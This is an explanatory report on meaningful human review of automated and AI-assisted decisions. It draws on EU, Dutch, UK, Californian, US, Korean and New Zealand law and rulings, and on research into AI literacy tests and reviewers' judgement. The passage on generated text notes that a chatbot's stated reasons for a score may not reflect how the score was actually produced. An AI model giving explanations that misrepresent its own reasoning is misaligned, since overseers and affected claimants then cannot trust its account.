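Data protection law already covers the warehouse worker's claim, whatever happens to the AI Act's timetable. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of help with rent would clearly have such an effect.

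Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if the caseworker plays a real part in the decision. If he only clicks "approve", the office has made an automated decision and needs one of the three exceptions listed in Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must also let the person ask for a human to intervene.

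Human review therefore helps determine whether the rule applies, and it is also one of the safeguards the organisation must offer when the rule does apply. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains both functions for the similar British rules. Under the AI Act, by contrast, adding a reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class.

The word "meaningful" comes from EU guidelines, not from Article 22 itself. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes these guidelines, under which human oversight must be more than "a token gesture" and an organisation cannot escape the article "by fabricating human involvement". The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, but *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) still described it in October 2026 as the provision that restricts automated decisions.

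### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

The EU Court of Justice rejected this defence on 7 December 2023, in Case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection, because the agency would have escaped Article 22 by not deciding on loans, while the bank could not have explained a score without knowing how it was calculated.

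The Court examined how much the score influenced the outcome, not what the bank's staff understood or checked. If the benefits office refused nearly every claim with a score above 80, a claimant could argue that the score of 81 was itself the decision, even though a caseworker signed the letter. The judgment concerned a private agency and a loan, so extending it to a public office is plausible but not settled.

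The threshold for "strongly" is also unclear. A caseworker who reads every file and agrees with a good tool 95 times out of 100 has the same agreement rate as one who reads nothing and overrides it five times at random. To tell them apart, a court needs evidence of what each caseworker did.

### Uber and Ola: real and symbolic review

The Dutch courts had to look for that evidence when drivers sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola for information about how the companies' systems had treated them. The GDPR gives people a right to information about the logic of automated decisions, but according to Metikoš (2023), scholars have long disputed whether that right extends beyond decisions covered by Article 22. Whether a human had really made the decisions therefore affected how much the drivers could find out.

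Uber had permanently closed some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said that software only flagged possible fraud and that a specialised team then investigated, following internal protocols and using its experience. Two members of the team had to agree before an account was closed. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the lower court accepted in March 2021, based on this explanation, that humans had been meaningfully involved.

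On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. Uber's account of the procedure was much the same. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes fraud software with dozens of rules, followed by two employees whose protocols required them to analyse other facts as well. But according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found that Uber had not shown that the work of its risk team in Kraków was much more than a purely symbolic act. Nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, and then based its decision on that conversation.

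Human involvement is symbolic when a person takes part in the procedure but nothing shows that this can change the result. Adding a second reviewer does not fix this, because two people can approve the same alert as thoughtlessly as one. Hearing the affected person helps because it can bring in facts the software does not have, such as the sister's loan in the benefits case. Uber could not prove that its employees had investigated every case thoroughly. They may have done so, and the ruling does not establish that they were careless or badly trained.

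The Ola case raised less doubt about human involvement. In March 2021 the lower court ordered the company to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, which van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe as the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation. On appeal the drivers also asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of rides. WageIndicator's summary of the appeal ruling cites a company privacy policy that described automated decisions without human intervention. The appeal court held that Ola had wrongly refused the requests, and that drivers must receive enough information to understand or challenge a decision.

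A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. The case concerned other deactivations between 2018 and 2022: temporary blocks on suspicion of fraud, and temporary or permanent blocks for low customer ratings. The French regulator, CNIL, which had received the original complaint, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention" (*Automated decisions*, 2026). A spokesperson told Reuters that Uber's policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber has ended the practices and appealed, and there is no final judgment, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

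Fining a company for having no human reviewer gives other companies a strong reason to appoint one, but does not establish how competent that reviewer must be.

### What the Dutch regulator expects of a reviewer

The Dutch authority addressed that question in a March 2025 consultation draft, which is more specific about competence than Article 22. According to the draft, reviewers need the knowledge and skills to make the decision themselves and a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. The authority argues that without that understanding, they would have to redo the whole process to know how much weight to give the output. It suggests asking whether reviewers know basic statistics, whether they know which factors the algorithm takes into account, and whether they could decide without it.

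These questions cover knowledge of both the job and AI, and few people may have enough of both. In medicine, for example, the authority suggests a "team in the loop", in which the people who decide on the substance work with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm. The benefits office could do the same by giving caseworkers a statistician to call when a score makes no sense.

Reviewers must also be free to consider information the algorithm did not use. In one of the draft's examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment. If reviewers cannot take such facts into account, the decision may still count as solely automated. In another example, a manager notices at once that an alert concerns the wrong employee, but the employee still suffers the consequences because nobody has told the manager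 how to correct the system.

The draft also includes a simple check, which is to have reviewers decide several cases before they see the algorithm's output and then compare the results. A difference does not show whether the reviewer or the algorithm was wrong, but a reviewer whose answers always change to match the output is probably adding little. The authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the final version calls for adequate AI literacy, genuine authority to override, training, and monitoring that includes override rates. This is a regulator's reading of the law, and a court could disagree.

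### The United Kingdom: "meaningful human involvement"

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, as the benefits tool does with its score.

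The Act does not define "meaningful", but a minister can make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that settle whether particular kinds of case meet the test. The Act sets a separate and much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore apparently not count as entirely automated if an officer could have intervened but never looked at the screen.

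Britain used to prohibit decisions made without meaningful human involvement, with a few exceptions. The new law generally allows them with safeguards, but keeps tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records, or relies on a legal basis called "recognised legitimate interest". The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

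The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, has proposed criteria for meaningful involvement. The draft in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) expects the reviewer to:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- be "suitably trained and qualified" to grasp how the system reaches its outputs, where its limits lie and what risks it carries
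- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, since that happens long before any individual case. Merely entering the data doesn't count either. The organisation should also keep a record of what the human did.

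In the ICO's example of real involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The example is surprisingly lenient, because the ICO does not mention whether the manager asks why the employee was late. Given the example of the dentist's appointment, the Dutch regulator might not accept this review as sufficient.

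These criteria are still provisional. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and in November ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". The guidance would evidently help organisations, since ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that they apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

### California, US federal agencies and South Korea

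California has a binding definition that includes the reviewer's competence. It is in the state's regulations on automated decision-making technology, which were adopted in 2025 under its consumer privacy law and took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing or jobs, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties specific to it. These include notifying people in advance and, with exceptions, letting them opt out.

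As adopted, the regulations apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. For human involvement, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

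Suppose a loan officer in Sacramento reads every file carefully and may overrule the software, but wrongly believes that a risk score of 81 means an 81 per cent chance of fraud. On a plain reading of the definition, she does not know how to interpret the output, so her involvement doesn't count and the business has the same duties to its customers as if no human were involved. Few rules depend so heavily on what one employee understands. But the definition includes no test of that understanding, so a business can simply declare that its staff know how to read the score until somebody challenges the claim.

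In April 2025, the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-21, which gave US federal agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. These are systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so agencies cannot avoid these duties by adding a nominal reviewer.

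As issued, the memorandum requires agencies to ensure that the people who operate such AI have enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret its output, act on it and manage the risks. The training must be periodic and specific to the system. Agencies must also provide suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability. The word "assessment" is rare in this field, and it most naturally means checking whether operators can do the job. But the memorandum doesn't specify a method or a pass mark, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual practices.

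South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires businesses that provide high-impact AI to arrange human management and supervision of it, alongside duties on risk management, explanation and documentation. When the Act took effect, the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. As enacted, the Act defines high-impact AI by its field of use and its effect on life, safety and basic rights. The definition does not mention a human reviewer, though officials may consider human involvement when they classify a system. The Act does not specify what the supervising person must know, so it is less informative about competence than the other two rules.

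### New Zealand's guidance for regulators

Non-binding guidance can be more concrete. The Ministry for Regulation's *Empower your people*, part of a New Zealand series for public bodies that enforce rules, says staff need a working understanding of how AI produces its outputs, why these can be wrong and where the tool's limits lie, though they need not be technical experts. The ministry warns that without this understanding, review becomes superficial because people defer to output that looks authoritative, especially under time pressure.

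It expects people in regulatory work to know how training affects a model's reliability and fairness, how to question outputs for bias, accuracy and relevance, and how to recognise common failures such as hallucination, in which a model invents things. They should also know how their organisation preserves the right to appeal to a human decision-maker. An inspector could quickly turn most of this into questions for her team, but could not do the same with the Korean Act.

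The ministry also recommends that reviews of AI pilots cover how human reviewers engage with the output as well as the output itself. But the advice is not binding on agencies, and a knowledgeable employee may still defer to the AI when busy.

### Why a nominal reviewer pays

If a rule requires only meaningful human involvement, an organisation saves money by appointing the cheapest reviewer it can find. An office could have each caseworker approve two hundred scores a day and declare that humans make all its decisions. If nobody challenges this, the office avoids Article 22 of the GDPR and keeps almost all the speed of automation.

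The warehouse worker is then worse off than if the office had admitted that the decision was automated. Under the British rules, an openly automated refusal would entitle her to information about the decision and to human intervention. If the office uses a nominal reviewer, it can reply that a human has already considered her case. She may still have an appeal under other laws, but she loses the safeguards designed for automated decisions.

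Public bodies can have a further reason to present their staff as real reviewers, because doing so can let them use automated selection without waiting for new legislation. In the Netherlands, a ministerial answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, discusses automated risk selection by the tax, benefits and customs services. It cites advice from the data protection authority that these services may select people for checks without a specific law, on several conditions. One sensible condition is that any consequences follow only after manual handling with meaningful human involvement. The advice itself (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024) also requires the agency to investigate the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically.

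The law has some defences against human review that is only a formality. SCHUFA lets a court consider how much weight a score carried in a decision, even if a person signed it off, and the Uber appeal shows that a company may have to prove what its reviewers did. Both defences depend on someone bringing a case. The French regulator received the drivers' complaint in 2020, but the fine did not come until 2026.

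If courts and regulators did check consistently, the same threshold would reward good practice, since an office could stay outside Article 22 only by training its caseworkers, giving them time and keeping records of their work. The British reform reduces the temptation to use a sham reviewer in another way, by allowing organisations to automate openly, though they may then decide that they don't need a real reviewer either.

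The American memorandum and the AI Act avoid the problem by tying their duties to the use of the system. The drawback is that an office whose caseworkers decide every claim themselves must meet the same requirements as one whose caseworkers merely click to approve the system's output. That seems reasonable where benefits or liberty are at stake, because an outsider cannot tell the two offices apart without checking.

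The table compares what each text requires or recommends for the human reviewer. "Accountability" here means telling reviewers what they are answerable for, or at least making someone answerable.

| Rule or guidance | Understanding | Judgement | Accountability | Authority | Assessment of the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Dutch guidance, 2025 | Yes | Yes | In part: reviewers should know what the organisation expects | Yes | Recommended: trial decisions, override rates |
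| UK Act, section 80 | No | No | No | No | No |
| ICO draft, 2026 | Yes | Yes | In part: a record of the human's involvement | Yes | No test, though the reviewer must be "qualified" |
| California's regulations | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes | Yes | Yes, without details | In part: human intervention | Required, without a method |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No | No | No | Only implied by supervision | No |
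| New Zealand's guidance | Yes | Yes | In general terms | In part: human oversight and appeal | Recommended: reviews of how staff engage with outputs |

The two statutory tests of "solely" automated decisions, in the GDPR and the UK Act, have no entry in any column, so regulators and courts have had to supply the content. Only the American memorandum requires the person to be assessed. To comply, an agency must first decide what its operators should know about an output, and then find a way to check whether they know it.

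## Understanding what an AI output is

Operators should know different things for different kinds of output. The benefits caseworker gets a risk score and a written summary from the same tool, on the same screen, but the two go wrong in different ways. Someone who interprets scores well may still trust a bad summary.

### Scores and flags

To interpret a score or a classification such as "flagged", an overseer needs to know what the tool predicts, from which data, for which population and at which threshold.

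The rent tool's score shows only how closely a claim resembles past problem claims. Some of those claims involved honest mistakes, so even a correct flag may point to someone who miscounted her hours. Investigators also find problems only in the claims they open. If they used to concentrate on people with irregular work, the tool will probably give such people higher scores.

In the warehouse worker's case, the data are the documents that were in the file on Monday night. The population is the people whose past claims the developers used to build the tool. If the government opened rent support to students next year, the caseworker would have good reason to distrust students' scores, because the developers built the tool without any student claims.

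The threshold is the score above which the office treats a claim as suspect. Suppose it is 80, a number somebody chose. With a lower threshold, the office would catch more irregular claims but also check more honest people's files.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose the office receives 1,000 claims and 2% of them are irregular, meaning they contain a false or mistaken statement. The tool flags 90% of the irregular claims and 10% of the regular ones.

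| | Irregular | Regular | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 116 flags, 18 are right, which is about 16%. The same calculation works with proportions:

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 0.16

The result is low because regular claims are so common. Ten per cent of 980 is much more than 90% of 20. Statisticians call the 2% the base rate.

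This gives a test question: "About 2% of claims are irregular. The tool flags 90% of irregular claims and 10% of regular ones. It has flagged the claim in front of you. How likely is it that this claim is irregular?" The usual wrong answer is 90%, which confuses the share of irregular claims that the tool flags with the share of flagged claims that are irregular. The mistake affects how a caseworker treats people. If he believes that nine out of ten flagged claimants have misstated something, he will probably hear the sister's loan as an excuse. If he knows that the real figure is about one in six, he will expect to find nothing wrong with most flagged claims.

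He could also overcorrect by ignoring the tool. A flagged claim is still nearly eight times as likely to be irregular as a claim picked at random, so a flag is a good reason to read the file carefully, but not to refuse the claim.

The supplier's advertised accuracy would not help the caseworker much. The tool classifies 900 of the 1,000 claims correctly, so the supplier could truthfully call it 90% accurate, but a tool that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that language models' benchmark scores similarly mean little to an everyday user, and recommends simple summaries of how well a system can be expected to perform. A summary for the caseworker could be that about 16 flags in 100 are right.

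The share of flags that are right changes with the population. If the office used the tool only on claims that the public had reported as suspicious, and 20% of those were irregular, the same tool would flag 180 irregular and 80 regular claims in every 1,000, and 69% of its flags would be right. The share also changes with the threshold. If a stricter threshold flagged 60% of irregular claims and 2% of regular ones, then at the original 2% base rate about 38% of flags would be right, but the tool would miss 8 of the 20 irregular claims instead of 2.

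The 16% is an average over all flagged claims. The warehouse worker's score of 81 is just above the threshold, so if higher scores indicate higher risk, her claim is less likely to be irregular than the average flagged claim.

A harder version of the question leaves out the base rate, and the caseworker has to say what else he needs to know. Any chatbot can do the sum, but he has to realise that a number is missing.

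### Generated text

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. This produces smooth prose whether or not the content is right, so "she works 20 hours a week" reads just as well when the correct figure is 11. When a colleague summarises a file without understanding it, muddled sentences often reveal the problem. Generated text rarely contains such signs, so an overseer has to know that fluent wording is not evidence that the content is true.

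One question in AICOS, a published German test of AI literacy, misleadingly describes hallucinations as nonsensical or ungrammatical words and sentences, as *Items in the AICOS Long Version* shows. A caseworker who learned that definition would look for gibberish and miss the incorrect hours, because the grammar is perfect.

A cited source may not support the claim either. Suppose the summary had cited "employment contract, page 3" for the 20 hours. The contract exists, but page 3 gives the hours as "up to 20", which does not show how many she works. The caseworker can use the reference to find the passage, but he has to read it before he relies on the claim.

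Third, a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. If the caseworker asks a chatbot built into the tool why the claim scored 81, it may answer that the three payments looked suspicious, but that answer is also generated text. The score may even come from a separate statistical model, in which case the chatbot may have no access to how it was calculated. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, recent studies found that users are often unaware that language models' explanations can be inconsistent or fail to reflect how the model reached its answer. The stated reason can still give the caseworker something useful to check in the bank statements, but he should not copy it into a refusal letter as the reason for the score.

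### What an overseer need not know

As a workable rule, the caseworker needs to know the facts that would change what he does with an output. These include the summary's cut-off date but not the number of layers in the model's neural network.

Results from a pilot study suggest that people can know what to do with an AI output without knowing how the AI produced it. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) gave 200 students draft questions for *GLAT*, a test of generative AI literacy. Only 27% chose the right description of what a large language model does, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But when another question showed them an AI summary of a research paper and asked for the next step, 72% answered correctly, apparently by choosing to check the summary against the paper. Choosing that option from a list is easier than checking the paper when busy.

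Some tests nevertheless include technical questions. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, object to GLAT's questions about tokens, the units of text a model processes, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and passes them to the model before it answers. They think wrong answers may show only that schoolteachers don't know the vocabulary. AICOS has questions on which type of algorithm best predicts how many games a basketball team will win, and on what happens during training if the learning rate is too high. These are fair questions for a developer, but a caseworker can oversee the rent tool well without being able to answer either.

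Retrieval is a less clear case. The caseworker needs to know whether the tool takes its statements from the claimant's file or fills gaps with general patterns from its training. He doesn't need to know the term "retrieval", so a good question would avoid it and use plain words. The technicians who monitor the tool over thousands of claims need to know more.

### How researchers test AI literacy

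Researchers usually study this kind of knowledge as part of AI literacy. Duri Long and Brian Magerko's much-quoted 2020 definition covers the competencies people need to evaluate AI critically, work with it, and use it at home and at work. GLAT is based on a later framework by Ng and colleagues, which has four dimensions: knowing and understanding AI, using and applying it, evaluating and creating with it, and ethics. Both describe what citizens and students in general should learn. An overseer needs to know less about AI in general but more about the outputs of one particular tool.

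Researchers measure AI literacy mainly with self-rating scales, on which people judge their own ability, and performance-based tests, whose questions have right answers. In the short version of *MAILS* (Koch, Carolus and colleagues, 2024), a self-rating scale, people rate themselves from 0 to 10 on ten statements, one of which is that they can assess the advantages and disadvantages of using AI. In a 2024 review, Tomáš Lintner found 13 self-rating scales and only three performance-based tests, though researchers have published several more tests since.

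GLAT, one of the newer tests, has 20 multiple-choice questions. Jin and colleagues selected them from 25 drafts by dropping those that did not separate strong from weak candidates, then tried the test on 355 students in higher education. The answers were reasonably consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha was 0.80, and researchers usually accept 0.70). The test is most precise for people slightly below average and less precise for the most knowledgeable, so an employer could use it to find staff who need training but not to identify experts.

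AICOS is longer and covers a wider range of adults. Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, collected 282 questions from existing tests and online courses, reduced them to 107, and kept 51 after trying them on 514 German-speaking adults. The final test takes about 22 minutes. Computer scientists did better than other people, and scores predicted results on a short quiz based on university computing exams. This is good evidence that AICOS measures knowledge of computing and AI. It is weaker evidence that the test identifies people who could oversee a fraud score, and none of the questions is about base rates or thresholds.

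The short version, AICOS-S, has 12 questions. According to Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, a review of tests for competent use of generative AI, its developers gave it to 2,131 German-speaking adults, whose median score was 8. They treat 4 as a low score and 11 as a high one, based on how the population scored. An employer can therefore tell whether a caseworker knows more than the average adult, but not whether a score of 8 is enough to oversee an AI tool. *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test* describes thorough tests as the better choice for high-stakes decisions and short ones as a way to save time in research. Appointing someone to oversee decisions about people's rent is surely a high-stakes decision.

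Employers should also read the questions before using them. One answer option in the German original of AICOS wrongly says that legal and ethical questions about AI are already fully settled. The English translation correctly says they are not yet fully settled, but the answer key still marks a different option as the only correct one. The question is among the 12 in the short version, so a well-informed English-speaking candidate could lose a point for a correct answer.

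Other questions are out of date. AICOS advises people who want to know whether they are chatting with an AI to make an ironic remark, because humans understand irony better. To test whether people know about training cut-offs, GLAT asks whether a language model is likely to summarise the latest financial market trends accurately in real time, but a chatbot that searches the web can now do this. As Verí recommends, a test should focus on lasting principles, and its questions about particular tools should be reviewed regularly.

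### Self-rated and measured literacy

People's ratings of themselves are a poor predictor of how they do on a test. A self-rating scale would still be convenient for employers, since a caseworker can fill it in within minutes and nobody has to write questions with right answers.

Verí combined three studies in which participants rated their own AI literacy and also took an objective test. The pooled correlation was 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.047 to 0.156. A correlation of 1 would mean that self-ratings rank people in the same order as their test scores, and 0 would mean that self-ratings are no help in predicting that order. Even at the upper end of the interval, self-ratings would account for less than 3% of the variation in test scores.

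These figures need some caution because all three studies come from one research programme and use versions of the same self-rating scale, MAILS. The largest, the AICOS-S study, supplies 77% of the weight and contains a discrepancy that Verí could not resolve. It reports a correlation of 0.05 and a p-value of 0.11, but with 2,131 people a correlation of that size should give a p-value of about 0.02. Perhaps fewer people completed both measures. Without that study, the pooled correlation is 0.107 and the interval runs from −0.747 to 0.828, which is far too wide to be useful. The review therefore gives no reason to accept self-ratings in place of test scores, but it does not establish the correlation in the population.

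Imprecise measurement explains very little of the low correlation in the AICOS study. The correlation was 0.04, and the usual correction for imprecision, using the reliabilities that Markus and colleagues report for the two measures, would raise it only to 0.05. It may be low instead because the self-rating scale and the test cover different things. A person may be right to think she is good at using AI in her work and still do badly on questions about machine learning.

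Zhang and colleagues dealt with this objection by building both measures on the same framework. They asked 288 trainee and practising teachers in Taiwan to rate themselves and to answer questions set in classroom situations. The 12 correlations between self-rated and measured factors ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, which is somewhat higher than in Verí's pool but still weak. These results make the general finding more credible because they come from another country and mostly from other researchers.

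Zhang and colleagues used a statistical method that sorts people into similar groups, and identified 43 teachers who rated themselves highly but scored lower on the test, and 59 who rated themselves low despite scoring near the average. An office that chose overseers by self-rating would appoint some overconfident people and pass over some competent but modest ones. It is unclear whether training helps, because the paper's results show overestimation only among teachers who had already learned about AI, but according to its discussion, overestimation was milder in that group than among teachers without such experience.

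Self-ratings may be even less informative in a workplace, where the answers have consequences. Knoth, Decker and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a holistic AI literacy assessment matrix*, warn that people may give the answer that makes them look good, and that self-assessment may be useful only if nothing depends on it. A caseworker who wants to keep his post, for example, has a reason to rate himself highly. The scales are still useful for measuring how confident staff feel, such as before a training course.

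### Whether knowledge carries over to real outputs

Even a good score on an objective test may not mean that someone handles outputs well. Verí divides what the various instruments measure into four domains:

- **Knowledge and use** covers what people know about AI and whether they can apply it.
- **Epistemic oversight** is what people do when an output makes a claim, such as checking where it came from and whether the evidence supports it.
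- **Reliance calibration** concerns how people divide the thinking between themselves and the AI.
- **Operational control** applies to AI agents that can act on their own, and includes limiting their permissions and knowing when to stop, restart or escalate.

Understanding belongs mostly to the first domain, while the second and third are closer to judgement. Verí warns against treating the four domains as steps on one scale, because someone who knows a lot about AI can still rely on it badly, and someone with little technical knowledge may check its outputs rigorously. Verí classifies GLAT and AICOS as mainly covering the first domain, but no second researcher has checked this classification.

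The best evidence that people who know more about generative AI work better with it comes from the study of GLAT, a test of that knowledge. Jin and colleagues gave 83 students with medical, healthcare and nursing backgrounds a bar chart, a network diagram and a ward map showing how two nurses worked in a simulated emergency. The students wrote a short analysis and answered six questions about the charts, first alone and then with new data and a chatbot's help. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on GLAT did 0.22 standard deviations better with the chatbot, after the researchers allowed for their first attempt, their skill at reading charts and their self-rated skill with ChatGPT. The students' ratings of their own ChatGPT skill did not predict how well they did.

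The effect is modest and the sample small. Skill at reading charts, the job knowledge in this task, mattered more than AI literacy. The researchers measured how well students understood the charts with help from a chatbot they had designed to make few errors. They did not test whether students noticed when the help was wrong, which is a caseworker's main difficulty.

Two other results in Verí's review are consistent with this. In a study of 800 Israeli adults by Klein-Avraham and colleagues, people who knew more about how to assess AI-generated knowledge trusted generative AI less. Lower trust may be healthy, but distrusting everything does not help a person spot the one wrong figure. Lau and colleagues developed a questionnaire about habits, such as whether people verify AI outputs. People with higher scores judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based tool. This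 self-rating did predict performance, perhaps because people can report their habits more accurately than their knowledge. But the result is stronger evidence for the value of habitual checking than for the value of knowledge.

However, Markus and colleagues themselves warn that AICOS measures only knowledge, which is often weakly related to behaviour. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring with AI suggestions. When the AI showed only a label and the label was wrong, the tutors' professional knowledge helped, but they were still wrong 66% of the time, compared with 76% for the online participants. When the AI gave only written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

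Information about a tool's past performance may not be enough either. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested several ways of supporting people who made decisions with an AI. People who saw a visualisation of its past performance still tended to follow it when it was wrong, whereas questions that prompted people to reflect on its suggestions helped them rely on it more appropriately. In the base-rate example, a caseworker who knows that 16% of flags are right still doesn't know which 18 of the 116 they are. He has to check the files to find out, and detecting errors in individual cases takes judgement.

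Understanding is therefore probably necessary for oversight, as the case of Wednesday's letter showed, but it is clearly not sufficient. An employer can reasonably use a test of understanding to rule out people who are not ready to oversee a tool, but should not appoint someone only because they passed it.

### General tests or tests for one tool

Knoth and colleagues argue for testing AI literacy in particular occupations as well as in general. They distinguish the generic literacy every citizen needs from literacy specific to a profession, which depends on its roles and tools, and treat AI ethics as a third type. They say a test of each type should cover knowledge, skills and attitudes. The argument is sensible, since a radiologist and a recruiter face different outputs and errors, but the paper is conceptual and offers no data.

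A little evidence supports it. In a 2025 study that Verí describes, Bogart and colleagues worked with a US Navy robotics training programme. They learned more about how well people could apply their knowledge of AI from a scenario that imitated the job than from general tests. However, the study covered only one programme, and the scenario does not provide a standard that other employers could use.

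General tests let an employer compare results with those of the hundreds or thousands of people who have already taken them, and nobody has to write a new test for each tool. A test set in an occupation also makes it harder to tell what a wrong answer means. If the caseworker misjudges the sister's loan, he may have misunderstood the summary or may not know the benefit rules. Jin and colleagues similarly warn that missing subject knowledge can look like poor AI literacy, so they measured skill at reading charts separately.

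For overseers, a few questions about the actual tool are still likely to be worth more than another twenty about AI in general, because the facts that matter most, such as when the summary stops, differ from tool to tool. The benefits office could start with these:

| Question for the caseworker | Right answer | Answer that should worry the office |
|---|---|---|
| What does a score of 81 mean? | The claim closely resembles past claims with false or mistaken statements | There is an 81% chance that she lied |
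| Which documents does the summary cover? | Those in the file when the tool ran | Everything in the file today |
| Of 100 flagged claims, about how many are irregular? | 16 | 90 |
| The summary cites the contract for the 20 hours. What does that tell you? | Where to check | That she works 20 hours |
| The chatbot explains the score. Can the explanation go into a refusal letter as the reason for it? | No, it may not be what produced the score | Yes, the tool knows its own reasons |

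These questions test whether he knows the facts. An employer could also ask him about work he has submitted, with the AI switched off while he answers. The office would have to update the answers to the second and third questions whenever the supplier changed the model or the threshold.

The third answer, how many claims are irregular, also takes some work to obtain, because the office has to investigate a random sample of claims, including ones the tool did not flag. Many offices may never have done this, and until they do, neither their managers nor their caseworkers can know how strongly a flag indicates that a claim is irregular.

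## Measuring judgement of reliability

To test whether its caseworkers can tell reliable outputs from unreliable ones, the benefits office needs outputs whose quality it already knows. Suppose it checks 200 of the tool's summaries against the files and finds that 20 are wrong. It then gives all 200 to two caseworkers without telling them which are wrong.

Adam approves all 200 summaries, so he is right about the 180 sound ones and his accuracy is 90%. Beth catches 16 of the 20 errors but wrongly rejects 18 sound summaries, so she is right about 178 and her accuracy is 89%. Adam scores higher, but only Beth oversees the tool, because the office would have got the same result without Adam. Accuracy is a poor measure here because nine in ten summaries are sound, so the score depends mostly on approving those.

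The override rate, the share of outputs a reviewer rejects, is easy to log, and the Dutch regulator recommends monitoring it. Adam's rate of 0% is a useful warning, since someone who really read 200 summaries should have found at least one of the 20 errors. But Beth's rate of 17% does not show that she reviews well, because rejecting 34 summaries at random would give the same rate and catch three or four errors on average.

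The office also has to decide what counts as one output. The warehouse worker's summary contained a false statement about her hours and a true one about the three payments. A caseworker who rejected the summary because of the payments would get credit for catching the error about her hours, which he never noticed. Peh and colleagues avoid this by counting how many unsupported statements the candidate corrects and how many true ones he changes. The examples below count whole summaries to keep the arithmetic simple.

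### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell whether a signal is present from how readily they report one. Psychologists first used it to study the limits of the senses, such as whether someone notices a faint signal against background noise. In oversight, the signal is an error in the AI's output, and the reviewer reports it by rejecting the output.

| | Output is wrong | Output is sound |
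|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects it | Hit | False alarm |
| Reviewer accepts it | Miss | Correct acceptance |

(Textbooks call the last outcome a "correct rejection", because the observer rightly rejects the idea that a signal is present. That name would be confusing here.)

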